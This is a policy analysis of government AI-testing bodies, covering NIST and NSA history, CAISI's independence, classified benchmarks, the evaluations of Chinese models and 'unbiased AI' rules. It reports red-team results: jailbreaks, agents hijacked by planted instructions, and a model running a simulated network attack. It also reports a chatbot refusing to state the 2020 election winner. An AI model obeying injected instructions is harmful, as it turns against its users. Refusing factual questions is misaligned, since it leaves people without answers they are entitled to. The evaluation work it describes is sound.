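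The NSA has had this kind of conflict of interest in its work with NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST writes encryption standards for the government's unclassified systems, and companies around the world use them. A 2002 law requires NIST to consult the NSA. Most of what outsiders know about how NIST came to approve a suspect program comes from *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. That document includes reports by outside experts.

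Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that look random. A program generates these numbers by turning an unpredictable starting number into a long sequence. Anyone who can predict the sequence can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four such programs. The NSA had supplied two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC).

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together to get other points. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but finding the number from the result is practically impossible if the curve is large enough. At each step the program has a secret number r. It calculates rQ and outputs most of the result, then calculates rP to get the next secret number.

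Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. Then

rP = r(eQ) = e(rQ).

Someone who knows the number e for which P = e × Q can multiply the program's output by e to get its next secret number and predict everything that follows. With ordinary numbers, if Q is 3 and e is 5, then P is 15. When r is 7, the output is r × Q, or 21, and the next secret number is r × P, or 105, which is also 5 × 21. Anyone can find e here by dividing 15 by 3, but there is no practical way to do the division on an elliptic curve, so only someone who chose P and Q with e in mind would know it.

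The program discards 16 bits (binary digits) of each result, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Discarding another 64 bits would have raised the number to more than a trillion trillion.

NIST had two warnings. In 2005, researchers noticed that P and Q could contain a back door. In 2006, other researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, which violated NIST's own requirements. Discarding more bits would have removed the bias and also made the back door impractical. The NSA said the bias did not need fixing, and NIST agreed.

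NIST responded to the first warning by adding a way to generate other points that nobody could have rigged. But it recommended the NSA's points and required products to include them to pass validation. NIST later explained that it had thought a back door unlikely and that the Defense Department was already using the program in its original form. The government's own use of a doubtful program therefore helped to keep it in a standard for everyone.

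NIST also had no specialist in elliptic curves. In 2007 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier warned publicly about the possible back door, and NIST replied that it had no evidence of one and no plans to withdraw the program. A NIST employee later told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to include a program that could have one.

In September 2013, newspapers reported on secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme whose aims included inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption products and influencing standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC. By then, more than 50 NIST-validated encryption modules contained it, and some versions of a popular toolkit from the security company RSA used it by default. NIST dropped Dual_EC in April 2014, citing "a lack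 of public confidence in the algorithm", according to EPIC's *Tech Standard Dropped Because of Suspected NSA Influence* (2014).

The back door is still only suspected. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven outside reviewers, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created one. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another reviewer, wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed the allegations from Snowden's documents. Anyone who stole the secret number e could have used such a back door as well as the NSA could, and Felten thought it would have made users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services.

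NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST develop its standards more openly and employ more cryptographers. The committee said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. It also wanted NIST to seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA wherever it hindered independent work. Vint Cerf of Google, another reviewer, wrote that NIST must not be subject to an NSA veto. Felten recommended designing standards so that back doors were technically impossible, which would make the NSA's intentions matter much less.

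NIST began to name NSA staff as co-authors of standards they helped write, and to require public review of NSA algorithms. John Kelsey, who worked on the Dual EC DRBG standard at NIST, doubted in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that new procedures would be enough. He thought the agency also needed more expertise of its own and a different culture. The same applies to CAISI, which would be in much the same position as NIST was in 2006 if it relied on the NSA for every cyber test.

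### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

The NSA also has to decide what to do with flaws that other people have put into software by accident. Some are zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker doesn't know about. According to Jason Healey and Michael Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026), the NSA found some so dangerous that its own hackers wanted to tell the makers. The government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

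An agency that finds a software flaw submits it for review, and other agencies with an interest in it give their views. They consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for intelligence. The agencies then decide together whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret for now, and they can reconsider later. A charter that the White House published in 2017 made the NSA the secretariat for this process.

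The government disclosed 39 flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It had first considered ten of them in earlier years. The appendix does not give the number of flaws the government kept secret, so the disclosure rate is unknown. It would be 95% if agencies considered 41 flaws, but only 20% if they considered 195. The office did not know how many of the 39 flaws the makers had fixed.

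Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes loopholes that let the government withhold some flaws from review. Congress's intelligence committees receive the number of exclusions in a classified report, so only a few legislators can ask about them.

AI could overwhelm a process that considers flaws one at a time. People publicly disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google research in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of the flaws that AI had probably found let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of the others. If a model found 3,000 flaws in government tests and a committee spent two hours on each, the review would take almost three years of 40-hour weeks.

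Officials could concentrate on reviewing the worst flaws. Attackers were seen exploiting only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and a CISA official said that most could be safely ignored, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. But someone would then have to decide which flaws are too minor to review, and the NSA might want to use some of those flaws.

More powerful models also weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* put the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading ones. If that is right, many attackers may be able to find a flaw next year that only Mythos can find today. Keeping the flaw secret would then be less useful to the NSA, and American hospitals would be in danger sooner.

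The Vulnerabilities Equities Process deals with individual flaws, while the June order covers models that can find thousands. Delaying one model by a month could therefore affect far more flaws than the 39 the government disclosed in a year.

### Classified benchmarks

The NSA has a good reason to keep its tests secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Merve Hickok, 2026) criticised the classified benchmark but accepted that classifying it prevents adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. If the benchmark covered 50 ways of breaking into a network, a foreign intelligence service that saw it would look for a way it didn't cover.

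However, secrecy also hides mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and a model counts as covered if it completes at least 140. A model completes 134, but the scoring software counts eight failures as successes, so the model scores 142 and counts as covered. If the benchmark were public, the developer could run the test again and find the error. If it is classified, the developer may not learn the score. The order has agencies inform developers only "as appropriate", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company cannot decline the label, even though it can decline to give the government access.

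Favouritism would be even harder to detect. If two rival models both scored 142, officials could label one and decide the other's result was within the margin of error. Each developer would know at most its own result, so neither could complain about the different treatment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

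The public has heard two accounts of the same secret test. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to Rudd. An anonymous official then said that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A model that can break into classified systems is much more dangerous than one that can only identify possible ways in. Outsiders cannot check which account is right, and the administration had reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments.

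The Dual_EC reviewers wanted people to be able to check a standard without trusting the NSA. The NSA could make part of a classified benchmark checkable in a similar way by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions and the threshold before testing any models. This would reveal nothing about them, but an inspector with a security clearance could later use it to check that nobody had changed them for a particular company. The fingerprint would not help anyone find a badly written question.

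### The case for the NSA as a tester

VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and deal with an encryption crisis. That may be an overstatement, since CAISI also tests models' cyber abilities. But the NSA has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters, including some of the world's best codebreakers. NIST's lack of even one elliptic-curve specialist shows the risk when a civilian agency doesn't have such people.

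The NSA also has secure facilities and can test a model against real classified systems, as intelligence agencies did with Mythos. Few civilian testers could get permission for that. The NSA also knows what foreign hackers can already do, so it can better judge how much a model would add to their abilities. A civilian tester might be alarmed that a model can exploit a certain flaw, while the NSA might know that three foreign intelligence services have been exploiting it for a year.

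The NSA has sometimes used its secret knowledge to make a public standard stronger. In the 1970s it helped change some internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, an encryption method from IBM. It also argued for reducing the key from 64 bits to 56, which weakened the standard by leaving only 1/256 as many possible keys, and Felten knew of no technical justification for that. Nobody explained the table changes, and outsiders suspected sabotage. For years they were about as suspicious of those changes as of the shorter key. Academic researchers later discovered a new way to attack such methods and realised that the table changes protected the standard against it.

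## Who controls a testing body's staff, subjects and publications

A civilian tester can win trust by publishing its results, which the NSA can seldom do. CAISI published its results until June 2026, when White House officials told it to stop.

A testing body is independent if nobody with an interest in its results controls its work. Outsiders can control that work through the body's appointments, budget, reporting line (whom its managers answer to), choice of models and publications. Control over any of these can change what the public learns, even if the staff run every test honestly.

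Whoever appoints the director influences which specialists the body hires. A director who knows mostly about cybersecurity may hire few biologists, and the public then hears little about biological weapons. The budget limits how many tests the staff can run. If a model's safeguards fail on average once in every 200 attempts, testers who can afford 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance of seeing a failure, while those who can afford only 100 have a 39% chance. Both could report their results truthfully, but the testers with less money would more often report finding no failures.

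The reporting line affects who reads a draft first. An official might ask for a second check only when a finding would embarrass a favoured company. Even if these extra checks were sound, they would delay the unwelcome findings, perhaps until after the model's release.

Suppose a testing body examines ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious fault in four of each. If officials let it publish only the Chinese results, readers learn about four faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones. They would learn the same if officials had let it examine only the Chinese models, so they cannot tell from the reports whether officials restricted what the body tested or what it published.

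### CAISI's directors and budget

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House asked him to resign four days later, less than two months after the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials attributed the request to the government's feud with the company, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

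A developer's rivals could reasonably worry that a director who recently worked there would favour it. The usual remedy is to keep the director out of decisions about the former employer. Excluding everyone with such a background would rule out many of the best specialists. The White House does not seem to have had a general rule against appointing people who had worked for developers. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, and he was still in his post when Transformer described the agency in July. The comparison is imperfect because he has less power than a director, but it suggests that the objection was to Anthropic in particular.

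Burns's successor was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, who resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head and still held both jobs in November. An acting director can keep the tests going, but probably finds it harder than a permanent one to refuse a request from the White House.

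Sources put CAISI's annual budget at either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress provided $10 million for CAISI, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to a letter from members of the House of Representatives, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's figure of about $15 million adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI is receiving over two years. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) left out the loan and put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million.

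A third of this year's money therefore comes from a loan that will run out. A bill in the House would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still less than a quarter of the British figure.

### The halt on public reports

In early June, officials including Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the June executive order into effect. White House officials had already made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Hindustan Times story. CAISI continued to test models and share the results inside the government.

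Security was a plausible reason for the halt, because a public report on a model could reveal some of what officials wanted the classified hacking test to keep secret. But some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and he could have had both motives. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

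Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public results help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese products. The reports he praised were all about Chinese models.

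CAISI published again within weeks, releasing assessments of two Chinese models. The first, on 17 July, covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and the second, released with UK AISI on 23 July, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Associated Press said in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but the halt had at least these two exceptions.

Even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In December 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points roughly 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 did not measure this. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the commerce secretary about the omission in August. According to the committee Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he cited reporting that linked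 it to the lack of a permanent director. However, CAISI's May evaluation of another Chinese model also left out censorship, and Fall did not resign until July. A small staff may simply have given priority to tests of hacking ability.

### Closeness to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a report by The Information relayed by CNA. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

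An informal arrangement is harder to check than an official transfer, because there may be no document saying who can delay or change a report. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. In September, Cairncross's office reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for records about the government's testing framework, but the office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

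Others thought that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI lacked influence over the June export controls on Anthropic's models, even though Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president.

British experience gives this view some support. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the institute had more influence across its government than CAISI had across the US government. But a tester can advise a leader without taking instructions from the leader's staff, so CAISI's director could brief Kratsios on every test and still decide what to publish. There was also no sign of extra money for CAISI by November, when the Associated Press still gave its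 budget as $10 million.

OpenAI has also supported CAISI. In June it called for the agency to have more resources and responsibilities, and an executive praised the agency's sophisticated testing. The company may think CAISI does good work, but it may also prefer testers it knows over intelligence officials who could delay its models. Its praise is therefore weak evidence that CAISI is independent.

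### The evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of China's frontier models. NIST says CAISI's duties also include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The office therefore has a secondary interest in finding that American models are better.

In its first major report, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model won on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

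The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents that carry out tasks by themselves, and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models.

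Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI, however, called the results preliminary, said that its measurements had known limitations and did not claim that any model was superior in general, according to MeriTalk. A politician who controls the announcement can therefore change what most people learn about a test without changing its results.

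In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that its report contained no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data. He was right about the lack of evidence, but CAISI's main security findings were about weak safeguards, which can be dangerous without any sabotage. His criticism applies better to Lutnick's statement.

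CAISI's safeguard comparisons are also open to question. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It did the same with GLM-5.2 in 2026, while the American models in its safeguard tests had the extra filters that the public gets. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that tests of the Chinese companies' online services might give different results. Testing the weights makes sense if the concern is criminals who download the model, but it is a poor guide to what Z.ai's online customers can do.

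### How CAISI measured DeepSeek's lag

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI estimated that the model was eight months behind American models, while DeepSeek's own results showed it about level with American models released two months earlier.

CAISI used a statistical method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the whole table of results. The chance that a model solves a task is

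p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then puts ability on a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Subject | Available to the public | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
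|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71% | 32% (estimated) |

V4 Pro did much worse on the two benchmarks that the public cannot see, possibly because its training included questions from well-known public tests. But PortBench may also test different skills, and DeepSeek cannot inspect it to find out. The gap was also large on the public hacking benchmark, so secrecy is not the whole explanation.

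CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have dropped the ones that favoured DeepSeek, but it still had to decide how to weight them. It gave five subjects equal weight, so hacking, with one benchmark in this evaluation, counted as much as mathematics, with three. Because DeepSeek's V4 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics, counting every benchmark equally would probably have made the gap smaller, although CAISI's choice was also reasonable.

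The report also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, CAISI had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was even more favourable. It judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar overall to an OpenAI model from six months earlier. None of the publicly known attacks hijacked it. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. An office trying to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to do that.

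Outside testing confirms part of this. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports a score of 51 for GLM-5.2 on the company's general index, compared with 44 for V4 Pro. It also reports that GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of longer tasks, so the size of the American lead is less certain than the ranking among open models. The article does not cover resistance to misuse, so it cannot confirm CAISI's findings on safeguards.

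### What the choice of subjects shows

All these reports could be accurate and still give readers a lopsided picture, because they describe in detail how Chinese safeguards fail and include American models mainly for comparison. But the comparisons can be alarming too, since a report that shows an American lead in hacking also shows that the American model could do more damage if misused. On a test of writing attacks on browser software, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 21%.

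CAISI has practical reasons to write about Chinese models. It can download open weights without permission, whereas American developers provide their unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if CAISI publicised their faults. But these reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because voluntary testing does not have to be secret. In late 2024, under its old name, the same office published joint reports with UK AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

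The choice of subjects is therefore evidence of what officials want the public to read, but not of CAISI's staff skewing the scores. The favourable findings about V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are evidence against such skewing. To look for bias in the tests themselves, outsiders would need CAISI to run its secret benchmarks on Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability and publish both sets of results, whatever the outcome.

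The Kimi K3 assessment is harder to dismiss as American promotion because a British body shared the work. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers noted that the network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies.

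### UK AISI's money and ministers

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI and more than three times the staff, and its work on American models is more visible. Developers publish a system card with each new model, describing the model's abilities, risks and tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found but none that CAISI had.

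This may mean that the British testers are better at finding faults, but the developers write the cards, and CAISI might have reported faults privately or asked the companies not to mention them. Still, the public learned more about weaknesses in these American models from a foreign government's testers than from the US government's. UK AISI also depends on the developers to disclose what it finds, since a company could leave an embarrassing finding out of its card.

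The institute isn't independent of British ministers. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed it, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services. The agreement with OpenAI also covered closer technical work with the institute. A minister who had just announced such a partnership would be reluctant to publish a report that the partner's model was unsafe. The conflict remained after the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which leads AI adoption in the civil service.

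### Who tests American models first

In September 2026 an American official, Cairncross, had more influence than British ministers over which new models UK AISI could test. His office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

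A senior US official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This reason is serious because Britain's intelligence services had reportedly obtained access to an earlier Mythos model through UK AISI, and even a friendly government could use such a model to find flaws in American networks. The official added that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy allowed British tests after American ones or officials had not applied it consistently.

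Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only, and it was the first Anthropic model the institute did not test before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners.

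The request meant the companies had to choose between excluding a tester they had worked with for years and displeasing the White House, according to the Politico report that enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* relayed in Greek. The risk of displeasing the White House was real for Anthropic, which had lost 18 days of sales to export controls in June.

Washington reversed the decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But a test can be much less useful if the tester gets the model second. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release, US agencies take 30 days and a thorough British test takes three weeks. UK AISI then has ten days before the release, so it can either run about half of its tests in time or finish them all 11 days after the release, when customers are already using the model.

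## Government requirements on what models say

Outsiders can seldom see a developer's safety work, but anyone can ask a chatbot who won an election and compare the answer with last year's. If a government has preferences about such answers, anticipatory compliance should be easier to measure there than in safety work. The US government puts its preferences into purchasing rules, while China tests a model's answers before the public can use the model.

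### The American purchasing rules

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy large language models, the kind behind chatbots, only if they follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

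A vendor can therefore meet much of the second principle by disclosure, for example by showing the agency the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every conversation). The order is less clear about unintended slant. It says models "shall be neutral", but it only forbids developers from building in a slant on purpose.

The White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), its guidance of 11 December. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

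- the developer's policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

If an agency thinks the planned use requires more information, it can ask for details such as bias test results, content filters and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. In March 2026, Lawfare criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

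The contract must make these requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then also pays for removing the model. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a stricter clause for the contracts it handles. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government test a model at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" without showing the vendor the questions. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

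The final clause took effect on 19 October. It drops most references to the principles and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, as Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government can still test for unsolicited ideological content and suspend a model at any time. The clause caps a vendor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the order. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

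Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the cuts reflected how unworkable the principles were, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase against a vendor they disliked.

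The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the guidance contains templates for the Pentagon's buyers, who may adapt the wording but must comply with the order. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's answer may have broken the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. OMB had exempted national security systems from its requirements but encouraged agencies to apply them to those systems too.

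### The case for letting a buyer demand neutrality

A government that buys a chatbot to draft letters to taxpayers can reasonably insist that the letters contain no political opinions, as it would if civil servants wrote them. The order's supporters can also point to a real fault in one company's image generator, which produced inaccurate pictures of popes, Vikings and America's founders by changing their race or sex. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, and it lets vendors choose how to comply.

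Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, called the order unconstitutional. In a letter to AI companies, he urged them to fight it and wrote that the government should not use its purchases to press them into adopting political viewpoints. However, under the First Amendment, the government can more easily defend setting specifications for a product it will use itself than punishing a contractor for what the contractor said.

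I think the supporters are right about the principle only if someone can apply it evenly, and the order names the dogmas of only one side. OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle five months later, and GSA's first draft put them back. People also disagree about what counts as bias. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the computer scientist Talia Ringer told NPR that most of the supposedly "woke" answers she had seen were refusals to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims. An official who regards such a refusal as ideological would be asking for a less truthful model, which would go against the order's own first principle.

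### When a purchasing rule changes the model everyone uses

A developer that wants to satisfy the government can change its public model or make a separate version for federal customers. Suppose a federal contract earns the developer $30 million a year in profit, and a separate version costs $12 million a year, mostly because the developer has to test it again after every update. If changing the public model would lose $5 million of other business, the developer changes it, and the public also gets the answers the government wanted. If the change would lose $20 million, the developer makes a separate federal version.

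The size of the contract does not affect whether the developer builds a separate version for the government or changes its public model, as long as the contract is worth more than the cheaper option costs. A government that buys only a small share of a company's output can therefore change the product for everyone. If the separate version cost $35 million and changing the public model cost $40 million, the developer would give up a contract worth less than $35 million.

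A developer can easily make a separate government version when a system prompt is enough, because it only has to write different instructions for the same model. GSA's first draft would have tested each system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor could have passed without changing its public chatbot. A developer can also maintain a more distinct government version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. Keeping separate versions becomes expensive when the government's demand concerns training, and the order's text refers to how developers build their models. A company that sells the same office software to agencies and businesses may also prefer not to maintain two assistants in it.

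A developer can satisfy the contract by giving the government a separate version of its model, but this may not satisfy the president. When he signed the order, Trump encouraged "all American companies" to reject what he called Marxism in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Officials can see what the public chatbot says, so a developer that also needs their goodwill over exports or a model release has a reason to change the public version too.

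### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted Trump about the 2020 election, but began declining "political questions" while he was still speaking at the launch.

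The next morning, the chatbot refused to tell a reporter who had won the 2020 election, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. By that afternoon it was answering the reporter again, as Lotz (2026) described in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested some innocent explanations. Gemini and Grok might handle such questions differently, the site might have reused stored answers, or the question might be so close to the chatbot's threshold for refusing political questions that the result was due to chance.

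The headline over Weissert's story says the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, in The Straits Times, reports that it was unclear whether officials had changed any settings. The chatbot was still contradicting Trump about inflation on the second day. If officials did intervene, they were using the ordinary control that a site's operator has, and Google and xAI need not have anticipated anything.

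The episode shows how the order's two principles, truthfulness and neutrality, can conflict. The winner of the 2020 election is a matter of record, so a truthful model has to give an answer that one side dislikes. The chatbot instead classed election results as political commentary, which may seem neutral.

### China's tests before release

China directly regulates what models say. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Services not available to the public in China are exempt.

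In China, a company first tests its own model. It then sends the local branch of the regulator a report, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials run their own tests before the national regulator decides whether to approve the model. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one developer in Hangzhou failed at first and got no clear explanation. The developer asked other companies for advice, made some guesses and passed on its second attempt months later.

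China's current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, which set the thresholds below. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Developers must write three banks of questions and test the model on a sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum questions | Minimum sample | To pass |
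|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce prohibited content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third question bank stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every question about China. It must include questions on the country's political system, history and ethnic groups. The standard is more careful than a plain ban because it also penalises models for refusing too much.

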